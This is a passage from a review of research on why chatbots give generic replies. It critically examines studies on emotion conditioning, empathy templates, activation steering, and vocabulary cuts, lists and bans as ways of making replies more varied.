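| Plain model, MMI re-ranking | 0.0379 | 0.1473 | 0.0200 | 0.1403 |
| Emotion loss and mixture, MMI re-ranking | 0.0406 | 0.2030 | 0.0305 | 0.1431 |

Conditioning on an emotion did little to increase variety. On film dialogue, the Emotional Chatting Machine scored within 2% of the plain model on both measures. Placing an emotion vector before the message lowered every score, by up to 11%. Supplying the vector at every decoder step raised distinct-2 by 7% on film dialogue and 2% on subtitles. Song and colleagues reported a fourfold rise from an emotion vector, but their plain model had a distinct-2 of only 0.0120, which left far more room for improvement.

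The scores may not measure genericness in the usual sense. Colombo and colleagues computed them over 200 candidate replies, apparently the candidates for one message, because they also picked out the messages with the most varied replies. A chatbot that offered the same 200 candidates after every message could still score well on such a test. (Re-ranking a fixed list would not change its score, though, and the re-ranked systems do score differently, so the exact calculation is unclear.)

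### Emotional words or rare words

The best results without re-ranking came from combining the emotion loss and the emotion mixture. Both rely on a dictionary that rates 20,000 words from 0 to 1 on pleasantness, intensity and power. Words missing from the dictionary get a neutral 0.5 on each scale, unless the dictionary lists a word with nearly the same spelling.

The emotion loss changes training. It compares the average ratings of the person's reply with the average ratings of the words that the model considers probable, and adds the distance between them to the ordinary loss:

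loss = −log p(person's reply | message) + μ × distance between the average ratings

The weight μ sets how much the distance counts. If the person's reply averages 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 on the three scales and the model's probable words average 0.5 on each, the distance is about 0.24. The model can reduce it by giving more probability to pleasant, intense and powerful words. The ordinary loss rewards only the exact word the person used, but the added distance also rewards words with similar ratings. If the person wrote "lovely", the model is rewarded slightly for making "delightful" more probable.

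A model trained with the emotion loss alone is never given an emotion to express. It still raised distinct-2 on film dialogue by 6%, almost as much as a model given the emotion vector at every decoder step.

The emotion mixture changes how the model chooses each word, by combining two sets of probabilities:

p(word) = λ × ordinary probability + (1 − λ) × emotional probability

The model starts with a fixed amount of emotion to express and subtracts the ratings of each word it writes. A word's emotional probability is higher the closer its ratings are to the amount that remains. The model combines these emotional probabilities with its ordinary ones, and training sets λ, the share given to the ordinary ones. Halfway to the maximum reply length, λ switches to 1, so the rest of the reply depends only on the ordinary probabilities and stays grammatical.

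This formula makes the emotional probabilities nearly flat. The ratings lie between 0 and 1, so the distances for any two words can differ by at most 1.73, and the best-fitting word is at most 5.7 times as probable as the worst. With a vocabulary of 42,000 words, no word's emotional probability can exceed about 0.00014.

Mixing in nearly equal probabilities lowers the probability of common words and raises that of rare ones, whatever their emotion. With λ at 0.9, a word with an ordinary probability of 0.3 falls to 0.27, while one with a probability of one in a million rises to about three in a million. The mixture therefore works somewhat like label smoothing, which also gives every word a little probability. Used alone, it left variety on film dialogue unchanged and raised distinct-2 on subtitles by 8%.

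Colombo and colleagues similarly attribute the gains to both methods promoting less frequent words whose emotional ratings are close to those of the words people used. If so, the gains may come mostly from moving probability away from common words. Jiang and colleagues' frequency weights did that directly, without emotion, and also made replies more varied. Colombo and colleagues did not test a version that favours rare words regardless of emotion, so they cannot separate the effect of emotion from the effect of using rarer words.

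MMI re-ranking is a second comparison without emotion. On film dialogue, it raised the plain model's distinct-1 by 24%, twice the gain from the two word-level methods together. The word-level methods scored slightly higher on distinct-2 (0.1530 against 0.1473), but on subtitles MMI scored higher on both measures.

### What re-ranking added

The strongest evidence for the emotional system comes from combining it with MMI re-ranking. On film dialogue, the combination beat the re-ranked plain model by 38% on distinct-2. On subtitles, it beat that model by 53% on distinct-1 but only 2% on distinct-2. The larger gain was on a different measure in each dataset, which is hard to interpret, but the emotional system scored higher in all four comparisons.

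The system's re-ranking score penalizes candidate replies whose emotion differs from the requested one, but Colombo and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero for these diversity figures. They later chose a weight of 4.2 by asking 12 people to match 400 replies with facial expressions. They did not report diversity with the penalty switched on, so its effect on diversity remains unknown.

The penalty was on during the test of which replies people preferred. For each of 45 messages, three annotators chose a favourite from eight replies. Four were the plain model's top replies with MMI, and four came from the emotional system, one each for fear, anger, joy and surprise. The annotators chose an emotional reply 96 times out of 135 (71%).

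As in the tests of the Emotional Chatting Machine, the plain model's top candidates may have been near-copies. If the four MMI replies were effectively the same, an annotator choosing at random among the five distinct replies would pick an emotional one 80% of the time. The MMI replies were probably more varied than that, since Colombo and colleagues used messages for which MMI had produced its most varied replies. But the 71% still partly reflects the wider choice of emotional replies.

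People noticed the change of tone. On a pleasantness scale from 0 to 1, the faces they chose averaged 0.20 for fearful replies and 0.68 for joyful ones, compared with 0.47 for the plain model with MMI. These averages cover only replies that people found strongly emotional. People had more trouble recognising replies meant to express surprise. Emotion conditioning barely affected grammar, with 79 to 84% of emotional replies correct, compared with 83% for the plain model.

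The printed examples show how a reply can change in tone without becoming more specific. The plain model replies to "Be careful, I have a knife" with "Don't worry about it." The emotional system replies "I'm going to marry you" when set to joy and "I'm going to kill you" when set to anger. Five of the 12 emotional replies begin with "I'm". When set to surprise, the system replies to a different message with "You've got to be kidding me", which would fit almost any message.

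Colombo and colleagues did not report reply lengths, although their re-ranking included a small reward for each word. The emotional examples are three to nine words long. Shorter replies raise distinct scores, so they could account for some of the gain in variety.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Emotional Editing Constraint Conversation Generation* (2019) uses a different measure and gives emotion conditioning some further support. Its chatbot edits replies with templates to make them more fluent and more emotional. The paper measures how varied the words are at each of the first ten positions in a reply, which is a sensible check because so many dull replies share an opening. The plain model's words varied least. But editing can vary the wording whatever the emotion, and the paper attributes the plain model's dullness partly to the fixed order in which it writes words.

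### Choosing the emotion automatically

The Emotional Chatting Machine requires someone to request an emotion, which is impractical in ordinary conversation. *Emotion-aware Chat Machine* presents a system that predicts a suitable mixture of emotions from the user's post and uses it to write the reply. The paper compares this system with three others on Weibo posts, using greedy decoding for all of them. For the two earlier emotional systems, the requested emotion was the one that most often followed the post's detected emotion in the data. Three graduate students judged 200 replies from each system.

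| System | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Suits the post (%) | Emotion appropriate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.0608 | 0.2104 | 39.0 | 81.5 |
| Emotion vector | 0.0628 | 0.2370 | 28.0 | 79.5 |
| Emotional Chatting Machine | 0.0551 | 0.2022 | 35.5 | 87.0 |
| Emotion-aware Chat Machine | 0.0745 | 0.2749 | 41.5 | 88.5 |

The Emotional Chatting Machine's replies were the least varied of the four, behind even the plain model's, but judges found its emotions more appropriate than the plain model's. The developers suggest its replies varied less because the emotion was chosen automatically and was often "other", the category for text with no clear emotion. If so, the model was mostly asked for neutral replies, and the test is weak evidence of what a strong emotion would do.

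The emotion vector had the same automatic choice and still raised distinct-2 by 13%, but its replies suited the post only 28% of the time, compared with 39% for the plain model. Some of the extra variety probably came from replies that made no sense.

The new system improved on the plain model in every column, with distinct-2 up by 31%. But it also had the advantage of starting with pretrained word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), while the other systems' vectors started as random numbers. Part of its network used vectors that other researchers had trained on a very large Chinese vocabulary, and another part used vectors trained on two million Weibo sentences with sentiment labels. The comparison didn't include a version of the new system that started from random numbers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from emotion. The gain in relevance was also small,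 at 83 suitable replies out of 200 against 78.

In one example post, the writer complains that nobody finds them handsome in a photo. The plain model generates a question about how the writer took the photo, while the new system generates "This photo looks great! Really great!" The new reply is kinder, but it would suit any photo.

### Empathy training and reply length

*EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) measured both the length and variety of replies from Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned Zephyr on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 25,000 short conversations, each based on one of 32 emotions. They then used preference training (DPO), in which the preferred reply was the one a person had given and the rejected reply came from a conversation with the opposite emotion. The trained model does not receive an emotion to express, so this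 method uses emotion more loosely than one that supplies an emotion label.

The table compares replies to 2,540 test conversations. Specificity here measures word rarity, and the "brief" version is the original model with a length cap and instructions to write short messages.

| Replies from | Average length (characters) | Unique replies (%) | Different opening words | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
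| People | 65 | 99.4 | 370 | 0.30 |
| Original model | 152 | 99.6 | 31 | 0.30 |
| Original model, brief | 75 | 91.6 | 35 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned | 55 | 94.1 | 48 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned, then preference training | 63 | 99.9 | 256 | 0.29 |

Fine-tuning on emotional conversations cut the average reply from 152 characters to 55. Preference training then raised it to 63, about a dozen words and close to the human average. Both stages brought replies close to the length of those in the training data, as expected if models learn reply length from their training data.

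Preference training made the fine-tuned model less generic. Its replies began with 256 different words instead of 48, and their specificity rose from 0.22 to 0.29. This is better evidence that emotion helps than most older experiments offer, because average reply length hardly changed.

But the rejected replies came from other conversations, so they differed from the preferred ones in subject as well as emotion. A stock phrase that fits many conversations can appear among both the preferred and the rejected replies, so training does little to favour it. A reply specific to one message is preferred only for that message. Wu and colleagues had similarly reduced generic replies by penalising random replies, without using emotion. Sotolar and colleagues did not compare their method with a version that chose the rejected replies without regard to emotion.

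Shortness and sameness are closely linked. The brief version used the same weights as the original model but halved the length of its replies, which raised the share of duplicates from 0.4% to 8.4%.

Raters with an education in psychology or social work strongly preferred the original model's long replies on four aspects of empathy, and rated the human replies below the models' replies. Sotolar and colleagues attribute part of this to a known bias towards longer answers, which they could not fully remove. The preference is therefore weak evidence about whether the long replies were less generic. More than 2,500 of these replies used only 31 different opening words, which suggests that many of them started alike.

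### Steering and prompting current models

Researchers can now change a language model's emotional tone without training it. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, did so by changing the numbers that pass between the layers of the network, known as activations. They fed the model Reddit comments labelled by emotion and averaged its activations for each one. They then computed a "style vector" for each target emotion and added it while the model wrote:

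style vector = average activation for the target emotion − average activation for the other emotions

new activation = old activation + λ × style vector

Here λ is the steering strength. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, answered 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a business review, with six emotions and eight values of λ from 0 to 0.35. Then 190 people rated how strongly each text expressed each emotion, from 0 to 7.

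| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at the greatest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. It also spilled over, as texts steered towards anger seemed more disgusted and sadder as well.

Diallo and colleagues also measured word entropy. For most emotions, entropy stayed about the same up to a strength of 0.15 to 0.2 and then fell, as did ratings of how easy the text was to understand. Moderate steering therefore made the emotion stronger without making the vocabulary more varied, and strong steering made it less varied. This is some of the clearest evidence that tone and variety can change separately. But Diallo and colleagues measured entropy within each text and did not compare texts written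 for different prompts, so their results cannot show whether a steered model repeats itself from one message to the next.

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features that people can often interpret. They found the features linked to 26 emotions in English and Chinese, and report that steering models with them shifts the emotion of the output in a stable and natural way. They studied whether a model's emotional tone can be controlled, not whether its replies become more varied.

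*MultiTalk* (2021), which predates current models, also tested emotion and variety separately. In its dialogue tests, crowdworkers read ten replies together to judge variety, but rated replies one at a time on whether each expressed the requested emotion. A model trained on extra emotional examples expressed the requested emotions slightly better, but its replies were less predictable as measured by a general language model.

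Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put the emotion in the user's message instead of requesting it in the reply. They added a sentence expressing happiness, anger or another emotion before questions on mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. The accuracy of three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, usually changed very little. Stronger wording ("I am extremely sad") increased the effect only modestly, and choosing a suitable emotion for each question improved accuracy more reliably than using the same one for all of them. Most of these questions have a single correct answer, often a number or one of a few options, so the results don't show whether emotion makes open conversation less generic.

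Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested emotional prompts on GPT-4o mini, an older model. Factual accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but the tone of the replies changed more. When the model gave feedback on mathematical solutions, encouraging prompts drew a more positive reply than the plain prompt in 73% of comparisons, while insecure prompts did so in 27%. The same model wrote the prompts, gave the feedback and judged which reply was more positive, so these percentages could partly reflect its own tendencies. They also measured toxicity, but not how varied the replies were.

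### Empathy by formula

Among emotional replies, stock phrases are easiest to see in empathetic ones. In *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the EmpatheticDialogues dataset to compare an early version of ChatGPT with systems designed for empathetic replies. In one conversation, where a user's dog has just died, four of the specialised systems gave exactly the same reply, "Oh no! I am so sorry to hear that," which would suit any other bad news equally well.

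Across the test set, distinct-2 ranged from 1.7% to 3.9% for the specialised systems, compared with 23.2% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's replies were also longer, averaging 21.8 tokens against 14.9, so its greater variety is not due to shorter text. Judges found ChatGPT more informative than the best specialised system in 79% of comparisons and less informative in 6%. ChatGPT was a far larger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of emotion, but it shows that designing a system around empathy was not enough to prevent generic replies.

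Zhao, Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT also followed a formula, often restating the user's emotion before adding anything else, and warned that this could become boring. It tended to rush into advice as well. In longer conversations about personal problems, an annotator preferred ChatGPT overall to a specialised system in 65 of 89 cases, but found it more empathetic in only 16 and less empathetic in 40.

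Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of formula in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They defined ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice and describing a similar experience. In their first study, they marked these tactics in replies to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. Three language models wrote 303 of the replies, and paid writers with a background in psychology wrote 290.

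They then looked for a sequence of tactics that would fit as many replies as possible. The resulting template can begin with sympathy, followed by paraphrasing and validation in any order. It then alternates between practical passages (advice, information and more paraphrasing) and supportive ones (validation, encouragement or a new way of seeing the problem). The template fitted 83 to 90% of the models' replies, covering 85 to 92% of the text in those replies, and 40% of the human replies.

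A template found by searching a set of replies will fit that set well, so the researchers tested it on replies that newer versions of the same models wrote to 1,000 other posts. It fitted 69% of replies from GPT-4o, 83% from Llama 3.3 and 60% from Qwen3. It fitted only 6% of the Reddit comments used for comparison, which were the top-rated comment of at least 100 words on each post.

The two human groups differ widely, so the comparison depends heavily on who is writing. Reddit users described an experience of their own, which the template leaves out, in 68% of their comments. Paid writers did so in 17% of their replies, and the models in the first study never did. Paid writers asked to be supportive work under conditions closer to a chatbot's, so their 40% may be the fairer human figure.

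Between 95 and 100% of the models' replies paraphrased the post, which makes them more specific than "I don't know", since a paraphrase of one person's problem rarely fits another's. But the replies tend to repeat the same order of tactics and much of the same advice. One model replied to someone enraged by a video game by naming the rage and the game, then suggested time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity, positive self-talk, talking to a friend and seeing a therapist. Apart from the time limits, this advice would suit many other kinds of distress.

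A distinct score would miss most of this repetition because the words change with each post. Ratings of single replies would also miss most of it. In the first study, raters gave the models' replies average empathy scores between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. Someone who brought the same chatbot a new problem each week would be more likely to notice the formula.

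## Whether changing the vocabulary makes replies less generic

Researchers have changed chatbots' vocabularies by cutting them to the most frequent words, splitting words into smaller pieces, choosing a short list of words for each message, and banning or penalising particular words. Cutting the vocabulary to the most frequent words can make replies more generic.

### Cutting the list to common words

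Generic replies consist of very common words, so a chatbot can still write them after its developers remove rare words from its vocabulary. Suppose a chatbot knows only ten words. From most to least frequent, they are "I", "it", "a", "don't", "know", "was", "had", "curry", "soup" and "lentil". In its training data, people answer "What did you have for dinner?" with "I don't know" 30% of the time, "It was a curry" 30% of the time and "I had lentil soup" 40% of the time. The table shows what happens if the developers remove the rarest words and retrain the chatbot on the replies it can still write.

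| Words kept | Replies it can still write | Probability of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | All three | 30% |
| 9 (no "lentil") | "I don't know", "It was a curry" | 50% |
| 7 (no "lentil", "soup" or "curry") | "I don't know" | 100% |

The stock phrase becomes impossible only when the list shrinks to four words, and by then the chatbot can say almost nothing.

Real vocabulary lists are much longer, so a cut does less damage. *Neural Response Generation with Dynamic Vocabularies* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used a list of 30,000 words, which covered 98.3% of the words in its training replies. If the missing 1.7% fell at random, about one ten-word reply in six would contain at least one word the model could not write. A list of that size also contains every word of a universal reply, because the earlier mathematical argument defines such a reply as using only the most frequent words.

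There is little direct evidence about the effect of cutting the vocabulary. *Topic-aware chatbot using Recurrent Neural Networks and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) describes a chatbot trained on film dialogue, with a vocabulary limited to the 18,000 most common English words. Its developers tried to steer it towards topics learned from other texts, such as Shakespeare's plays, but words like "thy" and "exeunt" were either missing from the vocabulary or rare in the films. The replies printed in the paper all consisted of generic, common words. This result is only anecdotal, because the developers did not compare the chatbot with one that had a larger vocabulary, and they attribute the result partly to the film data.

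### Splitting words into pieces

Splitting words into subword pieces, so that "lentil" might become "lent" and "il", avoids the loss of rare words. The model can then write any word, but it can still write "I don't know". Khayrallah and Sedoc recommend small subword lists, but their untuned chatbot had one and still favored the stock phrase.

The extreme case is a vocabulary of single bytes, the units in which computers store text. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) cut the vocabulary of the language model Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, left the rest of the network unchanged and continued training. The new model nearly matched the original on several general tests and did better on tasks that involve spelling, where one score rose from 75.2 to 84.0. It wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed, because each Chinese character takes three bytes.

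None of these tests measured whether the answers were generic. Zhang and colleagues found that 46% of the model's answers contained a repeated eight-unit sequence, compared with 6% for another company's model on the same questions. They do not give a figure for the original Qwen model, so we can't tell whether splitting caused the repetition.

### Choosing a word list for each message

Wu, Wu and colleagues built a chatbot that selects a small vocabulary before it writes each reply. They argued that a fixed list lets in words that have nothing to do with the conversation, and that frequent words of this kind lead to generic replies. Their model, which they called a dynamic vocabulary model, works in four steps:

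1. The encoder condenses the message into a list of numbers, h.
2. A selector estimates how likely each content word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb) is to be useful in the reply.
3. The model keeps the 1,000 most likely content words and adds 701 function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions.
4. The decoder writes the reply and divides all its probability among these 1,701 words. Every other word has a probability of zero.

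The function words stay on the list for every message, because a grammatical sentence needs them whatever its subject. For a content word, the selector computes

p(word is on the list | message) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where w and b are numbers learned separately for that word. "Know" is a verb, so the selector can leave it out and make "I don't know" impossible. It could also keep "know" for most messages, since the word is useful in so many replies. The emotion-word selector in the Emotional Chatting Machine is gentler, because it only shifts probability between two groups of words and removes none.

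Training the selector is difficult because the data do not contain the right list. A person's reply shows a few useful words but not the others that would have served just as well. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the list as unknown and add up over all the possibilities:

p(reply | message) = Σ p(list | message) × p(reply | list, message)

With more than 29,000 content words, the number of possible lists is far too large to add up. They instead maximise a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of this probability:

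Σ p(list | message) × log p(reply | list, message)

Training uses a few word lists drawn at random for each message. The decoder learns to make the person's reply more probable using the words on each list. The selector learns from the decoder's average log-probability per word, compared with a running average of recent results. If the running average is −3.0, a list that gives −2.5 becomes more likely to be chosen in future, and one that gives −3.5 becomes less likely.

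Wu and colleagues call this joint training. Before it, they train an ordinary chatbot and then train the selector to predict the words in people's replies. They also tested a simpler version that stops after these two stages.

### What the dynamic list changed

The training data were five million message-and-reply pairs from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. Three people who knew the forum well rated the replies to 1,000 test messages. They gave 0 to a reply that was irrelevant, ungrammatical or nonsensical, 1 to a usable reply that might not be informative, and 2 to a relevant, informative and interesting one. The rating guidelines listed "Me too" and "I don't know" as examples of replies that score 1.

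| System | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Rated 0 (%) | Rated 1 (%) | Rated 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.091 | 0.207 | 32.1 | 56.4 | 11.5 |
| Plain model with MMI | 0.151 | 0.378 | 30.2 | 55.5 | 14.3 |
| Latent variable | 0.143 | 0.346 | 25.2 | 56.3 | 18.5 |
| Topic words as extra input | 0.161 | 0.401 | 24.9 | 57.1 | 18.0 |
| Dynamic list, trained separately | 0.221 | 0.601 | 23.2 | 48.4 | 28.4 |
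| Dynamic list, trained jointly | 0.233 | 0.632 | 9.4 | 58.1 | 32.5 |

Distinct-2 tripled, and the share of informative replies nearly tripled. But the share rated 1, which includes the stock phrases, did not fall, so a user would still have seen about as many bland replies as before. The increase in informative replies was matched by a drop in replies that made no sense. Replies that did make sense were less likely to be bland, with the share rated 1 falling from 83% to 64%.

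The separately trained version gave almost as varied replies as the jointly trained one, so the list alone accounts for nearly all the extra variety. Joint training mostly replaced nonsensical replies with usable ones. Wu and colleagues did not report word rarity or reply length, and shorter replies may explain some of the gain in variety.

Their examples show the intended effect. One message asks why a pharmacy was the target of extortion. The plain model answers "That is a problem", while the dynamic model, whose top content words are "pharmacy", "medicine" and "fever", answers that the pharmacy sold fake products.

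Wu and colleagues also varied the number of content words on the list. In the table, "coverage" is the average share of the words in a person's reply that appear on the list. "Similarity" compares the average word meaning of the chatbot's reply with that of the person's reply.

| Content words on the list | Coverage (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 72.3 | 33.9 |
| 1,000 | 79.5 | 34.1 |
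| 3,000 | 85.2 | 29.6 |
| 10,000 | 92.6 | 26.3 |

Coverage rose with every addition, but similarity peaked at 1,000 words, so the gain came from keeping unsuitable words out. The closest available test of a severe cut is the row with no content words, where the chatbot had the same 701 function words for every message. Its replies were less similar to people's than those of the plain model, which scored 25.3 with all 30,000 words. However, the chatbot had trained with longer lists, and Wu and colleagues did not report how varied its replies were at each list size.

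The short list also cut decoding time by 40% compared with the plain model. The dynamic model goes through the full list once per message and then scores only 1,701 words at each step instead of 30,000.

### A list that shrinks as the reply is written

*Cue-word Driven Neural Response Generation with a Shrinking Vocabulary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changes the vocabulary within a reply. The model predicts a cue word, the rarest word it has yet to write, and uses it to guide each next word until it has written the cue itself. Then it predicts another. The model can use only words no rarer than the current cue, so the vocabulary shrinks as the cues get more common.

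In the ten-word example, a chatbot is going to write "I had lentil soup". Its first cue is "lentil", which leaves all ten words available. Once it has written "I had lentil", it predicts "soup" as the next cue, and the list drops to nine words. After "soup", the cue is the end marker. Every reply contains this marker, so its rarity is zero, and only the marker remains on the list.

This design does not prevent stock replies, because the chatbot can still start with the cue "know", which leaves only the five most common words and makes "I don't know" very likely. Its replies become more specific only if it learns to start with rarer cues.

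Wang and colleagues trained the model on 4.3 million pairs from Weibo. Three students judged whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific, using the criteria designed for Meena. The last row shows a version with a larger decoder.

| System | Sensible (%) | Specific (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 58 | 54 |
| Plain model with MMI | 58 | 58 |
| One keyword chosen in advance | 48 | 47 |
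| Shrinking list | 69 | 65 |
| Shrinking list, larger decoder | 72 | 68 |

Specificity rose by 11 to 14 points, but so did sensibleness. If the students counted only sensible replies as specific, as Meena's raters did, then 93% of the plain model's sensible replies were specific, compared with 94% with the shrinking list, and nearly all of the gain came from making sense more often. Some of the printed examples fit this reading. When a post complains that McDonald's has raised its breakfast prices, the plain model's reply is "Has McDonald's raised its price too?", and the smaller shrinking-list model's is "I want to eat McDonald's, too."

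Similarity to people's replies, measured with the language model BERT, was only 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than the plain model's on a 100-point scale. Wang and colleagues don't report reply length or distinct scores. They also didn't test cue words with the full vocabulary, so it is unclear whether the shrinking list did anything besides reduce computation.

### Emotion and a word list together

*An Emotion-controlled Dialog Response Generation Model with Dynamic Vocabulary* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines emotion conditioning with vocabulary changes. The researchers worked on AliMe, Alibaba's assistant for answering shoppers' questions. A classifier detects the emotion in the user's message, and a table written by hand lists suitable emotions for the reply. For an abusive message, for example, the table lists "aggrieved" and "regretful". The system picks one of the listed emotions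 at random and passes it to both the decoder and the word selector, so the emotion affects which content words the decoder can use.

Staff wrote one to three emotional replies to each of 132,118 frequent emotional messages, which gave 308,618 training pairs. The table compares the system with a plain model and with the dynamic vocabulary model of Wu and colleagues, which takes no emotion as input. BLEU-2 is BLEU computed on single words and word pairs.

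| System | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | BLEU-2 | Words on the list | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.512 | 0.415 | 2.79 | 50,000 | 68 |
| Dynamic list, no emotion | 0.595 | 0.646 | 3.21 | 4,000 | 94 |
| Dynamic list and emotion | 0.614 | 0.670 | 3.38 | 4,000 | 92 |
| The same, with the selector tuned further | 0.605 | 0.655 | 3.83 | 4,000 | 92 |
| The same, with selector and decoder tuned further | 0.604 | 0.658 | 3.71 | 6,800 | 92 |

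The dynamic word list raised distinct-2, a measure of variety, by 0.231, and adding emotion raised it by at most another 0.024. But Song and colleagues did not test emotion with the full vocabulary, so emotion might have added more without the list.

Neither remedy solved the problem of short replies. Song and colleagues write that most generated replies were shorter than the ones their staff had written, and they attribute this to short replies being "safer" during training. They do not give average lengths. Some replies were also still stock phrases. When a user wrote "Bullshit!" and the target emotion was "aggrieved", the system without further tuning replied "I don't know". The version Alibaba chose to deploy, with the selector tuned further, replied "Sorry, I was wrong."

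Song and colleagues collected no human ratings. They consider some generated replies better than the human-written ones, including "Mm-hmm, my little cute" as an answer to "Then wait patiently!", but readers may disagree.

### Banning and penalising words

The words that current language models overuse are often rare. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story", and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the names "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara". "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in contemporary English novels. These stories would score well on word rarity. A penalty on words that are common in human text would not suppress the overused words, so suppressing them requires targeting them individually.

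The crudest method gives a token a very low score so that the model never picks it. This works badly when a word consists of several tokens. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", for example, banning the first token also removes every other word that starts with it (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Antislop*, tested bans on lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases in stories by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. With the longest list, another language model's rating of the writing fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

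Their alternative lets the model write the whole phrase, then returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. A mild setting still allows a banned word when there is no good substitute. If the user asks for an essay on tapestry, "tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word 0.0005. The penalty lowers 0.99 to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times 0.0005, so the word stays.

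At full strength, the method removed every listed phrase without lowering the quality rating, but it slowed the model by 69 to 96%. So Paech and colleagues also trained the suppression into the model, which removed 83 to 92% of the listed phrases and kept quality within about one point. This training did not make the vocabulary more varied. On a scale where the original model scores 100, the trained models scored 101, 98 and 95 as the list grew from 2,000 to 8,000 entries.

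Many systems use a milder penalty that lowers the score of any token already in the answer, but this can fail when the vocabulary consists of very small pieces. Zhang and colleagues found such penalties ineffective in their byte model. This is probably because many different characters share each byte, so penalising a byte does not single out any word.

### Whether the repetition moves to another word

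Paech and colleagues counted only the phrases on their lists, so a new favourite phrase would not have shown up in the suppression figure. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* looks for exactly this. The researchers (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, then measured the probability that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories share a name:

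repetition = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of named characters. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, the repetition is 12/90, or 13%. The measure doesn't depend on a list of suspect names, so it also counts repetition of new ones. The researchers split the total into "known" repetition, from names that made up at least 2% of a model's characters before any remedy was applied, and "emergent" repetition, from all other names.

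They then gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Known repetition fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while emergent repetition rose from about 0.2% to 1.4%. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing one part makes another part swell. Some replacements were striking:

| Model | Top name before the ban (characters) | Top name after the ban (characters) |
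|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) |

Suppressing one name moves only part of the repetition to another. Total repetition fell by more than three-quarters, and less than a fifth of what the ban removed came back under new names. On average, the most frequent name's share of characters dropped from 21% to 8%. The researchers write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily", which is true of a few models but not on average.

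The ban's bigger drawback was that it made the names less natural. The share of characters whose first names appeared in official name registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters before the ban, but under it the model named 78 of them Zorvath, and its repetition nearly tripled.

A ban on names also left the rest of the prose alone. Distinct-2 was 0.976 with the ban and without it.

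The method that worked best had the model write the story with placeholders, propose five sets of names with probabilities, and reject any set containing a name that had come up too often. This cut repetition by 95%, and English names stayed fairly natural, with 44% registered. Most of the reduction came from the placeholders and the five sets, which cut repetition by 89% without any count of earlier names. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as asking for a story directly.

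The results concern names, which a program can swap without rewriting the rest of the sentence. The researchers expect banned phrases to be replaced in the same way, with a ban on "shimmer" producing more "glimmer", but they have not tested this. In early chatbots, a technique for increasing variety had similarly replaced "I don't know" with "I haven't a clue".

### Asking the model not to use a word

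A user without access to a model's probabilities can only ask it to avoid certain words. In the name study, a general request to avoid clichéd names did not help. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change could have been due to chance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that an instruction such as "do not use the word Paris" sometimes makes the forbidden word more likely because the instruction contains it. Still, giving the models a list of specific names to avoid worked much better than the general request, so naming forbidden words does not generally backfire.

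*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared telling a model which words to avoid with blocking those words as it writes. The test was the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a set of forbidden ones. On 194 Italian cards, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, followed the rules 34% of the time when the prompt did not list the forbidden words and 91% of the time when it did. When the researchers instead blocked those words and related forms, it followed the rules 96 to 98% of the time.

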